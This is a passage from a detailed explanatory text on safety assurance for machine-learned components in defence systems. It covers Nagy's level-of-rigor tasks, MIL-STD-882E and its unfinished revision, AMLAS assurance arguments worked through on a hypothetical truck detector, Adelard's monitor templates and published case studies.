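In the Navy team's imaginary mission, two pickup trucks carry two identical robots part of the way to the recipient. The robots walk the rest, by different routes if necessary, and must arrive at the same time. A learned mission planner chooses waypoints, which each robot follows using satellite navigation. Within a set distance of the recipient, a switch transfers steering to a neural network, which uses colour and infrared images to avoid obstacles and find the recipient. The streets may be wet and crowded, and some passers-by look much like the recipient in profile. The developers have plenty of synthetic training images but few real ones, and the background clutter is also synthetic.

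Conventional navigation handles most of the walk, but the network takes over where a robot could give a dangerous package to the wrong person. Late arrival is a less obvious hazard, because the recipient leaves after the first delivery and a late robot may hand its package to somebody else. The separate learned function that coordinates the robots' timing is therefore also a safety concern.

Nagy and Sivapragasam kept the usual table for functional hazard analysis and added three columns:

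- **Is it an "AI type" function?** It scores one point if its developers build it from approximations, such as simulated data, and one if they build it from a sample of a larger population. A single point is enough to trigger the extra analysis.
- **Does it need AI?** The developer explains why ordinary code would not do, and whether programmers could split the function into smaller cases and write rules for each.
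- **Does it need this much autonomy?** The developer records whether a person or a conventional device could check the function. If checks are not possible, the developer must describe its weaknesses and expected success rate, justify the training data, and say whether outsiders will review that data and validate the success rate.

The scoring rule covers more than neural networks. The truck's detector scores at least one point because its photographs are a sample. The scanner's program consists of written rules, but its stopping threshold may rest on an assumed braking rate. A strict assessor could call that an approximation and give the program a point too, so someone would have to use judgement to avoid requiring the extra work for conventional software.

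The team's other three recommendations concern subsystem hazard analysis, which looks for causes of hazards inside a component. The team proposed a hazard table much like the existing one and a second table that groups the required tasks under a new column called "Focus". One group of six questions covers corrupted inputs. The developer must say whether corruption calls for more training, whether it affects the choice of algorithm, and whether anyone can find or make enough realistic examples of it. Another group covers how the data arrives. A component that will receive one camera stream in service needs training data in the same form, while one that combines several sensors needs training data that reflects the combination.

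For the truck, these questions would lead the developer to check whether the training photographs include mud, glare and partly lost frames. The exercise shows that safety engineers can fit such questions into familiar tables, but it could not show that the answers make a system safer, because the team invented the system and never put it into service.

### Fourteen tasks across five stages

Bruce Nagy, a Navy research engineer who led that exercise, expanded its questions into fourteen level-of-rigor tasks across five stages of development: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm coding, and test and evaluation. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) explains the first nine tasks and the documents that should record them. (A CDRL, or contract data requirements list, sets out the documents a contractor must deliver.) Nagy's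 2022 slides of the same title list all fourteen tasks but give only the names of the last five, most of which are standard terms in machine learning or system safety.

| Task | What the developer does | Record | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores the function as "AI type" or not | AI justification report | Requirements |
| 2 | Explains why ordinary code would not do | AI justification report | Requirements |
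| 3 | Justifies the degree of autonomy | AI justification report | Requirements |
| 4 | Answers questions about realistic data, faulty inputs and oversight | Best practices report | Requirements, architecture, testing |
| 5 | Compares the importance of each attribute with its frequency in the training data | Alignment score in the measurement report | Requirements, architecture, coding |
| 6 | Sets and measures the share of data that contains the most important attributes | Coloured matrix in the measurement report | Requirements, architecture, coding |
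| 7 | Answers questions about whether the data is good enough and plentiful enough | Measurement report | Requirements, architecture, coding |
| 8 | Sets test data aside at random before any developer uses it | Test and evaluation readiness report | Requirements, testing |
| 9 | Sets targets for performance with incomplete inputs, then enters the results | Paired tables of requirements and actual figures | Requirements, design, testing |
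| 10 | Counts right and wrong answers for each class | Confusion matrix | Design, testing |
| 11 | Measures how well the component separates classes across all alarm thresholds | Curve and the area under it | Design, coding, testing |
| 12 | Balances fit to the training data against performance on new data | Bias and variance analysis | Design |
| 13 | Looks for causes of hazards inside the subsystem | Subsystem hazard table | Design, coding, testing |
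| 14 | Answers questions about the choice and limits of the algorithm | Notes of the discussion | Design, coding, testing |

Tasks 5, 6 and 9 are the most original. They all deal with attributes, the pieces of information a component learns from. For the truck's detector, these might be visible parts of a person, such as the head, shoulders and legs.

In task 5, people who know the mission rank the attributes by importance. The developer ranks them again by how often they occur in the training set, and a calculation turns the agreement between the two rankings into a score out of 10. Nagy gives an example from the mission planner that scores 8.3, and suggests that a score above 5, or even 7.5, might be reasonable. If the truck's users rank the head and shoulders first but most of the training photographs show people behind a parked vehicle with only their legs visible, the score would be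 low, and the developer would know about the mismatch before any tests began.

Task 6 groups the attributes into primary, secondary and further tiers, and calculates two ratios for each class that the component must recognise:

σ = number of primary attributes / number of all attributes

δ = number of examples with primary attributes / number of all examples

Suppose 4 of the truck's 10 attributes are primary and 12,000 of 20,000 photographs of people show them. Then σ is 0.4 and δ is 0.6. The developer plots this point on a grid that the program has coloured green, yellow and red according to operational needs. In the green zone, the developer supplies evidence about the data, success rates and the task 5 score. In the yellow zone, the developer must also justify why the component can still cope with the unexpected. In the red zone, the developer must also explain how something else will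 supervise it.

Task 9 covers absent attributes. Nagy distinguishes missing data, which a fault has removed, from sparse data, where the sensor works but has nothing to report. The developer states in advance how many examples of each class the training set should contain, how often each tier of attributes should appear, what success rate to expect from each combination, and how evenly the classes should be balanced. A second table records the actual figures, and the contract can allow a margin on each.

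Under Task 8, developers must not have access to the test pictures, because a network can do well on pictures it has already seen without having learned anything general. Where real data is scarce, Nagy recommends training on synthetic data and, if necessary, keeping all the real data for testing. He also suggests recording every access to the data in a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter.

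### How confidence selects the tasks

A program chooses one of five levels according to how much confidence it needs in the component. The level determines which stages the program must cover, and so how many times it must perform each task. A task required at three stages counts three times here.

| Level | Name | Stages covered | Task performances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly confident | All five | 32 |
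| 2 | Most confident | All except coding | 26 |
| 3 | Confident | Requirements, architecture, testing | 18 |
| 4 | Somewhat confident | Requirements, testing | 14 |
| 5 | Minimally confident | Requirements (tasks 1 to 4 only) | 4 |

At levels 3 to 5, the headings in Nagy's slides differ slightly from the task lists beneath them, and these totals follow the lists. The levels drop stages in the same order as MIL-STD-882E drops layers of analysis, so a component at criticality index 2 presumably needs level 2.

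That order suits hand-written software better than learned components. Nagy schedules the measurement in task 6 for the coding stage, because that is when the developers produce the training set. A program at level 2 skips this stage, so it would set target ratios but would not have to calculate the actual ones. Task 9 would reveal some shortfalls, since its table of actual figures contains similar information. But when the scanner moves the truck's detector from index 1 to index 2, one of the first checks dropped is on the data that the detector's behaviour depends on. A better scheme would move that measurement to a stage that level 2 keeps.

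### The Army's measurements

The Army's Armaments Center has sponsored research by the company OptTek and the University of Alabama in Huntsville on measuring data sets and trained models directly. *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, by Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, describes this research. One of the measures is a safety score, which weights each kind of right or wrong answer by how serious its consequences are.

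The weighting matters because accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Two detectors that each make 100 mistakes in 10,000 pictures are both 99 per cent accurate, even if one misses 10 people and raises 90 false alarms while the other misses 90 people and raises 10 false alarms. If a missed person is given 100 times the weight of a false alarm, the first detector's mistakes total 1,090 and the second's total 9,010. In the original version of the score, experts estimate the weights. Werner and colleagues suggest linking them to the severity categories in MIL-STD-882E to make them less subjective.

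Data can be scored from 0 to 1 on six measures: consistent representation, completeness, accurate features, accurate labels, uniqueness and balance between classes. A program could set a minimum for each. Its engineers could also deliberately degrade a data set to a chosen value and measure how much worse the component performs, which would show how much a failing sensor would affect it.

Other measures apply to the trained model. A robustness score gives the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's answer, and engineers can limit the search to dangerous errors, such as mistaking a person for a clear path. The team also used optimisation to search for inputs that make a model break a safety rule. They tried this on an open-source network that steers a simulated car behind a lead car. One search found states in which the network would turn wrongly, but those states could not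 occur in the simulation. Two further searches found manoeuvres by the lead car that made the network's car hit it or leave the road. Engineers can study and repeat these failures, which makes them more useful to an assessor than a statement that the training data was representative.

The Armaments Center has also looked at how to record such results. *Machine Learning Qualification Process and Impact to System Assurance* (Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, 2024) examines a process from the company ARiA and Arizona State University for qualifying data sets and models. It considers using data cards, feature cards and model cards, which are short standard summaries of what a data set, an input feature or a model contains and how far to rely on it.

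### The unfinished revision of the standard

None of this work is yet part of MIL-STD-882E. The Air Force drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) reports that the draft's cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors. It also named an AI criticality matrix and an AI criticality index, but these and the level of rigor for AI were still under development. Engineers could therefore see that AI would require extra work, but not how much for each degree of danger.

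AI may not need its own index. The existing one applies equally well to learned functions, so a committee could keep it and attach different tasks to it. But a small decision tree and a large neural network can have the same index, even though a person can read the tree but not the network. A separate index would be useful if it graded components by how far engineers can analyse them, as well as by how much harm they could do.

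The revision then slowed. In February 2021, the Department of Defense decided to set up a joint working group, which first had to consider whether an industry standard could replace MIL-STD-882E, because American law requires federal agencies to use such standards where practical. Hales reported that the group identified 31 candidates and found only one, GEIA-STD-0010, worth a full evaluation. The group rejected it in December 2022 because it had no mandatory risk matrix, did not require approval before exposing people to a hazard, and used language that was not contractually binding.

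The Defense Standardization Council nevertheless told the group in March 2023 to ask standards bodies whether they could meet the department's needs, and to list the gaps in MIL-STD-882E. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega reported that the request had still not gone out. Any revision F would come in increments, followed by a revision G.

Revision F does not appear to have come out by late 2026. GlobalSpec's catalogue page for the standard, *Standard Practice for System Safety*, lists the September 2023 amendment as the newest entry, and the Department of the Air Force was still using revision E in May 2026. American programs can therefore draw on Nagy's tasks as research, but the standard does not require them to use any.

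Military aviation has a separate handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, for judging whether an aircraft is safe to fly. The Air Force published a new edition, 516D, on 29 May 2026. *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026), an announcement on the website of the consultancy Dayton Aerospace, describes a new layout but does not mention learned functions. Each criterion now has a standard and a method of compliance, which separates the checks needed before flight testing from those needed before operations.

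The US Air Force's earlier advisory, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), does address learned functions and applies to all versions of the handbook. It warns that these functions typically do not meet all of the handbook's expectations for verifying software. It recommends that program offices consult Air Force specialists early, because their programs may need a special architecture and tailored criteria. The advisory contains no list of tasks like Nagy's, so each program has to work out its own criteria with the specialists.

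### Why use tasks at all?

One practical advantage of tasks is that a buyer can enforce them through the contract. The buyer can name a task, require a document that records it and withhold acceptance if the document does not arrive. Nagy collects the records of the first nine tasks into an AI development plan, which the government can add to the contract data requirements list.

Shared tasks also help reviewers compare programs. If two developers both fill in the tables for task 9, a reviewer can see that only one tested its detector on half-hidden people. According to Nagy and Sivapragasam, companies and government agencies currently vary widely in how they judge the safety of learned components and reduce the risks.

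A third advantage is that safety staff already know how to use hazard tables, criticality indices and levels of rigor. But someone who can read a hazard table may be unable to judge a bias and variance analysis. Green lists the safety workforce's lack of understanding of AI among the issues that such work raises.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), by Lugo and Davis, gives some support to the case for explicit requirements. They took two imaginary programs through the planning stage of the software acquisition pathway, the Department of Defense's main procedure for buying software. One program was for a learned system that recommends targets and the other was for a conventional flight planner. They judged whether official guidance was enough for staff to know what to do. For the flight planner, the guidance was generally sufficient on data, testing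 and cybersecurity. For the targeting system, it was explicit only about testing, and only if staff also found and used supplementary AI guidance. It was partial on data, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management, and human oversight.

Much of the missing advice existed, but in supplementary documents instead of the plans that programs have to write. Lugo and Davis conclude that program offices must rely on "inconsistent local interpretation". For example, a program might secure the rights to its training data but never specify how to record labels and versions, and later find that it cannot retrain the model. Lugo and Davis recommend building AI requirements into the existing planning documents and adding an AI route within the pathway, similar to what defenders of MIL-STD-882E propose for safety. The study's evidence is limited because one analyst made all the ratings and the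 study did not observe any real program.

Writing tasks into a standard can also make it too inflexible. Nagy notes that several earlier military software standards disappeared for this reason, and recommends a separate AI plan partly to avoid the problem. His own tasks show how it could recur. He developed them on a mission planner with 17 named attributes, which are easy to count. An image network learns its own features from pixels, so the truck's developer would have to pay people to mark which parts of the body each photograph shows, and the network might still rely on something else.

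### Would completed tasks show that the truck is safe?

The main objection to adding more tasks is that completing them proves that someone did the work without proving that it was enough. Suppose the truck has its scanner, the assessors agree on index 2, and the program adopts level 2. For task 2, the developer explains that nobody can write rules that define a person in pixels. For task 3, the developer cites the scanner as the independent check. For task 9, the users require the detector to find 99 per cent of people whose legs are hidden, with a margin of one percentage point.

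The tests include 400 pictures of crouching people, and the detector finds 364 of them, or 91 per cent. The task has exposed a dangerous fault that MC/DC would have missed. The developer adds more photographs of crouching people, retrains the network and reaches 98 per cent on a fresh set of test pictures. This is within the margin, so the record is complete, although the detector still misses one crouching person in 50.

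Whether that is acceptable depends largely on the scanner. If it misses one person in 1,000, and its misses are independent of the detector's, the two systems will both miss one crouching person in 50,000. But a scanner on the bumper may also be less reliable at detecting people close to the ground. If it misses one in ten of the crouching people whom the detector misses, both systems will miss one in 500, a hundred times as many. Separate power supplies and processors do not prevent such shared failures, and none of the fourteen tasks specifically requires a test for them.

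Defenders of the standard can fairly reply that the existing software tasks have the same weakness, and that a committee could set pass marks. The Army's measures would make this easier, because a contract could specify a minimum robustness score or level of data quality. Pass marks would exclude the worst components, and developers would find it hard to argue their way past them.

Someone would still have to justify the numbers. A 98 per cent detection rate might be enough on a fenced track where people rarely crouch, but far too low beside a workshop where mechanics kneel all day. A high score for data quality would not be conclusive either, since Werner and colleagues cite research showing that a data set's quality depends partly on its effect on the trained model. Nagy suggests a pass mark for task 5 as a reasonable expectation and does not derive it from failures in trials. Several of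 his other tasks consist of questions, such as how much training data is enough, and a developer can complete these tasks by writing down an answer.

Nagy also accepts that no training set can prepare a component for every surprise in war, and warns that unanticipated inputs can cause radical failures. He therefore requires a written justification as well as figures in the yellow and red zones of task 6. This justification is a small assurance argument within a prescribed task. Some engineers would go further and combine such tasks with a full method like AMLAS. Without a step of this kind, the truck's developer could deliver every required document, and the official could accept the risk, before anyone had tested the detector and the scanner together on a person lying in a rut.

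## How does an assurance argument for a learned component work?

The truck's developer may have test results for the detector and the scanner, but someone must explain why those results justify letting the truck drive near people. An assurance argument gives that explanation step by step, and engineers often draw it as a diagram. AMLAS, the University of York's method, provides partly completed diagrams for learned components and describes the work a developer must do to fill them in.

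### Goal structuring notation

Goal structuring notation is widely used to draw these arguments. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines its symbols. The truck's scanner is simple enough to show the main elements.

| Element | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, which must be either true or false | The scanner system stops the truck before it reaches an object on the track |
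| Context | Information that fixes what the claim means | "Object" means anything at least 30 centimetres high, and the truck's top speed is 30 kilometres an hour |
| Strategy | The way one claim breaks down into others | Argue over each step from detection to standstill |
| Justification | The reason for choosing that strategy | No other device takes part in the stop |
| Assumption | A statement the argument relies on but does not support | Mechanics keep the brakes in good order |
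| Solution | A reference to evidence | The report of the braking trials |

The strategy divides the top claim into three smaller ones: the scanner detects every such object at 20 metres, the program applies the brakes within half a second, and the truck then stops within 9 metres. Range tests support the first claim, timing measurements the second, and braking trials the third. At 30 kilometres an hour the truck covers about 4 metres before the brakes act, which leaves about 7 metres to spare. If the three claims are true and the assumption holds, the top claim follows. However, the context excludes a person lying in a rut whose body rises less than 30 centimetres above the track. The diagram shows this exclusion, and another part of the safety case has to deal with it.

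The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* ranks the kinds of support for a claim by strength. Formal proof and repeatable measurement come first, statistical estimates second and independent review third. Indirect reasons, such as the process the developer followed or the competence of its staff, come last. On that ranking, a claim that the detector is safe has the weakest kind of support if the only reason given is that its developer completed the required tasks.

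The ministry advises projects to draw the diagram early, use assumptions where evidence does not yet exist, and replace them as results arrive. It warns that a poorly made diagram can give "an unrealistic impression of rigour", because readers find it harder to notice a missing claim than to check a stated one.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Safety engineers reuse argument structures that have worked before as patterns, which have blanks for the details of a particular system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides one pattern for each of six stages in the development of a learned component. A later version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), revised the final stage. Each stage ends when the developer fills in its pattern, and the six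 completed patterns together form the component's safety case.

| Stage | Inputs | Activities | Evidence produced | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Decide which safety requirements the component must meet | List of allocated requirements | The component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
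| 2. Safety requirements | Allocated requirements; system and environment descriptions | Translate the requirements into measurable ones and validate them | Validation results | The measurable requirements are a valid version of the allocated ones, and the model satisfies them |
| 3. Data | Measurable requirements | Specify the data, produce three separate data sets and check them | Justification report, data generation log, validation results | The data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient |
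| 4. Model learning | Measurable requirements, development data, internal test data | Choose a type of model, train candidates, test them and select one | Development log, internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Measurable requirements, verification data, selected model | Test independently, and prove properties mathematically where possible | Verification results and log | The model satisfies each measurable requirement |
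| 6. Deployment | Selected model, system and environment descriptions, specification of the target computer | Record assumptions, check the computer, test the integrated component | Assumptions log, platform validation report, integration test results | The deployed component satisfies its allocated requirements |

Developers are meant to do this work while they build the component, and to return to earlier stages when a later one exposes a fault. If verification shows that the truck's detector fails in low sun, they may need more pictures, another model or a different requirement.

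### From the hazard to a measurable requirement

Suppose the truck's safety assessment allows one collision in every 100,000 encounters with a person on the track. If the scanner misses one person in 1,000, and its misses are independent of the detector's, the detector may miss one in 100. AMLAS lets the developer allocate a lighter requirement to a learned component when a conventional one provides redundancy, much as the scanner may lower the detector's criticality index under MIL-STD-882E. The allocated requirement contains no machine-learning terms: in 99 of every 100 encounters, the detector must report the person in time for the truck to stop.

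Stage 2 turns this into a requirement engineers can measure on a model. The detector's range is 40 metres and the truck needs about 13 metres to stop. At 30 kilometres an hour, the truck takes three seconds to go from 40 metres from the person to 15, and a camera taking ten pictures a second takes 30 in that time. The developer might therefore require the detector to report the person in three successive pictures before the truck is within 15 metres, in at least 99 per cent of approaches.

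That is a performance requirement. AMLAS also calls for at least one robustness requirement, which covers how well the model works when conditions vary. For the truck, the 99 per cent might have to hold across 36 combinations of posture (standing, walking, crouching or lying down), light (sun, cloud or low sun) and ground (bare ground, short grass or long grass).

The developer then has to check that the measurable requirements preserve the intent of the original. Experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a truck whose detector barely meets those requirements and see whether it hits anyone.

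### Data, training and verification

Data requirements must address relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the truck, relevance could mean that every picture comes from a camera mounted at the same height as the truck's, and completeness could mean that all 36 combinations appear. Accuracy covers the labels, including where to draw the box around someone half hidden by grass. Balance covers the number of examples of each kind.

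Label accuracy can greatly change the measured result. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which three specialists first labelled the images by majority vote and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when the researchers used the second set of labels.

The developer divides the data into three sets. The development team uses the first to build the model and the second to test its own candidate models. The third is for verification. The people who collect it look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they must keep it hidden from the developers. It does not have to be balanced, and should contain an unusually large share of hard cases.

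During training, the developers log their main decisions, including why they chose a type of network and when they stopped training. If several versions meet every requirement, the log must also record why the team preferred one. For example, one version of the truck's detector might miss fewer people, while another makes the truck stop less often for bushes.

Verification must include at least one independent check for every measurable requirement. A check can be a mathematical proof, but Hawkins and colleagues note that a guarantee about tiny changes to pixel values is little help in predicting how the network will behave in rain.

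Deployment can invalidate earlier test results. The truck's computer may need a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, so engineers have to repeat the tests on that computer. The system also needs ways to detect when an assumption no longer holds. For example, a light sensor could stop the truck at dusk because the safety case covers only daylight.

### The truck's argument from top to bottom

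One branch of the finished argument might run as follows.

| Element | Content for the truck |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The detector satisfies its allocated safety requirements on the tracks of one base, in daylight, at up to 30 kilometres an hour |
| Assumption | The system safety process has allocated the right requirements, including the limit of one miss in 100 encounters |
| Strategy | Argue over the detector's development and its deployment |
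| Requirement claim | In at least 99 per cent of approaches, for each posture, the detector reports the person in three successive pictures before the truck is within 15 metres |
| Data claim | The data is sufficient to develop and verify a model that meets this requirement |
| Data requirement | The data includes people in all 36 combinations of posture, light and ground cover |
| Data evidence | A count of the pictures for each combination, and a second person's check of a sample of the labels |
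| Verification claim | The model meets the requirement for crouching people in approaches that the developers have never seen |
| Verification result | 2 misses in 700 independent approaches |
| Justification | The developer's reasons for treating these 700 approaches as representative of service on the base |

Two misses in 700 support a miss rate below about 0.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so the result for crouching people is within the 1 per cent limit. Suppose the detector also misses 5 of 700 people who are lying down. The observed miss rate of 0.7 per cent is within the limit, but the 95 per cent upper confidence bound is 1.5 per cent. AMLAS does not specify which of these figures must be below 1 per cent, so the developer has to choose one and persuade the assessor that the choice is sound. If the assessor insists on the upper bound, the developer can run more trials, retrain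 the detector or ask the system engineers to keep the truck away from places where people lie on the ground.

### Where the developer must supply the reasons

AMLAS leaves similar decisions to the developer at every stage after scoping. In the second stage, the developer must justify the translation into measurable requirements and how it validated them. In the third, it must explain in a report why the data requirements are good enough, and separately justify any shortfall in the data. In the fourth, it must give reasons for believing the internal test results. In the fifth, it must defend its mix of tests and proofs and its choice of test data. In the sixth, it must show that the integration tests are adequate. The guidance includes figures, such as finding people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, but only as examples.

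The 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues includes two claims that it does not develop further, so the developer has no pattern to follow for them. A developer who tests the detector on an office computer must show that the computer is representative of the one in the truck. If the developer offers a mathematical proof, the developer must also show that the model in the proof behaves like the trained network.

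The worked example in the 2025 journal article shows why these explanations matter. Paterson and colleagues take a camera system that finds stop signs for a self-driving car, and derive three safety requirements for it:

- It must detect a stop sign correctly in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the planned path.
- The probability of reporting a sign that does not exist must be below 1 per cent in each frame.
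- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

They then replace all three with one measurable requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score for detectors combines precision (the share of reports that are right) with recall (the share of real signs found). A report counts as right only if its box overlaps the true one closely enough. For a single type of sign, the score is the area under a curve of precision against recall.

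A detector could find the sign in 90 of every 100 frames, draw every box perfectly and never raise a false alarm. Its precision would be 1 up to its maximum recall of 0.9, so it would score exactly 0.90 and pass. But it would miss the sign in 10 of every 100 frames, and the first safety requirement allows only five. Paterson and colleagues say that the developer must show that the chosen threshold satisfies all three original requirements. No honest justification could show this for the detector described here, and an assessor who read the attempt would have a good chance of finding the problem.

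The rest of the example depends on similar judgements. The developers divide six features, such as rain, fog and glare, into levels that give 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every viable one. Too few pictures show heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. The pictures come from Germany, so the developers must remove signs that British roads do not use. In an illustrative graph, the score falls below 0.90 once simulated fog passes a level of 0.5. This supports the safety case only if someone can show how thick real fog is at 0.5 and that the car will not meet anything thicker. The example's numbers do not come from trials of a real car.

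### How this differs from a list of tasks

AMLAS is also prescriptive. The 2025 version has 18 numbered activities and 36 lettered inputs and outputs, and the 2021 guidance uses "shall" for every required element. A developer has to keep the logs, separate the data sets and carry out the checks, whatever the component does. Much of this resembles Nagy's fourteen tasks, which also require data measurements and hidden test sets.

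AMLAS differs in requiring the developer to explain why each piece of evidence supports the claim above it. Under Nagy's task 9, the detector that found 98 per cent of crouching people passed because that rate was within the contract's margin. Under AMLAS, the developer would also have to argue that finding 98 per cent is enough to control the hazard on this base with this scanner, and an assessor could reject that argument while accepting the test result.

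This makes the reasoning easier to challenge but demands more from the assessor. An assessor can check whether a number is within a margin in minutes, but must understand statistics, neural networks and the base to judge whether 700 approaches represent a year of service.

### What AMLAS takes from the rest of the system

The first pattern contains an explicit assumption that the system safety process has correctly identified the requirements allocated to the component. AMLAS does not test this assumption, which Hawkins and colleagues say the safety case for the whole system should support with a full argument and evidence. AMLAS also takes the acceptable level of risk and the description of the operating environment as inputs.

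If this assumption is wrong, the truck could be far too dangerous even if every part of the detector's own safety case is sound. The limit of one miss in 100 came from treating the scanner's misses as independent of the detector's. If the scanner in fact misses one in ten of the people lying down whom the detector misses, the detector could miss only one in 10,000 before the truck exceeded the tolerated rate. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 approaches without a miss.

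AMLAS gives engineers some chance to catch such an error, because it requires them to analyse the model's outputs for new ways of failing, report these to the system's safety engineers and state any assumptions they uncover. Paterson and colleagues also recommend combining AMLAS with guidance for whole systems, such as SACE, York's method for autonomous systems in complex environments.

The method is also limited mainly to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it enters service. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises it for not fully addressing components that keep learning in use, and for having few tools to automate the paperwork. York does offer a prototype add-on for the drawing program Visio that builds the safety case as the developer works through the activities.

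### Adelard's templates for a sensor and its monitor

Another set of argument templates covers more of the system around the learned component. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British safety consultancy Adelard, wrote them for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and later changes to the system. The first two cover work that has to be done before AMLAS is applied.

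The templates use a different notation, called claims, arguments, evidence. It allows only five kinds of step between a claim and its support, such as dividing the claim into parts or defining it more precisely. Each step has a side claim giving the reason it is valid. The team also lists defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of an argument. The team describes the templates as scaffolding that users must adapt, because filling in the system's name is not enough to make such a case.

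For a learned sensor, the template supports the main claim with one branch on development and another on real and simulated trials. The development branch covers whether the algorithm suits the job, the software tools are reliable, the data is adequate and competent people followed a sound training process. Good development gives an assessor some initial confidence in the truck's detector, and trials then raise or lower that confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues call the side claim that combines the two branches "extremely important and technically challenging", and suggest a cautious form of Bayesian statistics, which updates an initial estimate as results come in.

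The evidence available at the time could support only weak safety claims. For example, if a self-driving system disengaged 110 times in 1.4 million miles, its developer might claim with 95 per cent confidence that it would crash at most 89 times per million miles. Conventional vehicles in the United States crash about two times per million miles.

Because a learned sensor is hard to trust on evidence like this, the monitor template adds simpler checks around it. Three types of guard watch for trouble, and a recovery function responds:

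| Part | What it checks or does | Possible version on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Environment guard | Whether conditions are outside those the sensor was built for | A light meter detects dusk |
| Health guard | Whether the model is in a state that suggests trouble | A program alters the picture slightly and checks whether the detector's answer changes |
| Behaviour guard | Whether inputs or outputs break known limits | A program notices that a person reported 20 metres ahead has vanished in the next picture |
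| Recovery function | Returns the system to a safe state | The truck slows down or stops |

In this example, the team keeps machine learning out of the guards because they need more assurance than the sensor they check. The argument has to show that each guard works, that the recovery is quick enough and that the combination keeps the system safe.

The last of these is the hardest, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge the limits. A tiny change in the picture can flip a network's answer, and the new answer can still look normal to a guard. If the detector never reports the person in the rut, for instance, the behaviour guard has no disappearance to detect. Overly sensitive guards can also cause danger, for example by making a truck stop suddenly in a convoy.

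Independence matters here as it did for the scanner, so the template requires an analysis of what the sensor and its guards share, including data, hardware and situations that are difficult for both.

### What happened when teams used AMLAS

Most published uses of AMLAS are in medicine, driving and space. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and Donnell, 2023) applies all six AMLAS stages to a component that detects fires from orbit. A small satellite cannot send every image to the ground, so it analyses them on board and sends an alert. The safety case focuses on two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, and traces how each stage controls them.

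The project produced a complete argument that others can examine, but no record of safe operation. On the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page, an engineer from the space company Craft Prospect describes the mission as simulated and says the company now uses AMLAS in other work. The University of York's *Practical guidance* describes a second component, which maps burnt land from the satellite's images after they reach the ground.

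Paterson and colleagues summarise three other applications. One team used AMLAS on the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Scoping and safety requirements were the hardest parts because the illness and its treatment are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree which treatments would be unsafe before they could turn the hazard into requirements and constraints, some of which applied to the training.

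A group led by Borg built a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. Of the systems with published safety cases, SMIRK is the closest to the truck's detector. The group found the operating context and the safety requirements especially important, used simulation to evaluate the system further, and reported that AMLAS helped it revisit earlier work systematically. Paterson and colleagues value this case because the group was independent of York.

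The main assumption of AMLAS is that the requirements it is given are sound, and the third application provides the clearest evidence about it. A system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer is in clinical trials and clinical use. During deployment, its users met hazards that the original analysis had not identified. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. This would have counted as a success in a simple tally of right and wrong diagnoses. The discovery led the team to reopen its hazard analysis, which is the source of the requirements. An equivalent for the truck would be a detector that correctly reports a person but places the box around only their head, so the truck misjudges how much room they need.

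Researchers have also begun to adapt the method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) uses the example of a vehicle that navigates to a destination in a goods delivery system, much like the supply truck. The third and fourth stages are harder to separate here because the reward influences which situations the vehicle explores, so a decision about training also determines what data it learns from. The next step is to try the method on a physical robot trained in simulation, which will also require showing that evidence from the simulator holds in the real world.

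These projects show that teams can complete the stages for different kinds of components, and that the early stages can force useful discussions between specialists. Paterson and colleagues describe the published studies as "some evidence of applicability" and are still evaluating whether the method produces clear safety cases. They also leave open how to set precise measures for safety requirements, how to justify the data on safety grounds and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid in service. The truck's developer would face all three problems, starting with whether to use the observed miss rate of 0.7 per cent or the upper limit of 1.5 per cent.

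## What do British and American military authorities ask for now?

AMLAS leaves the truck's developer to choose between an observed miss rate of 0.7 per cent and an upper limit of 1.5 per cent. In Britain, the official who owns the risk would have to settle it, under a directive that makes many development tasks compulsory but sets no pass marks. In the United States, the developer would still have to complete the software tasks in MIL-STD-882E, and would also have newer, mostly advisory guidance on AI.

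### What JSP 936 makes compulsory

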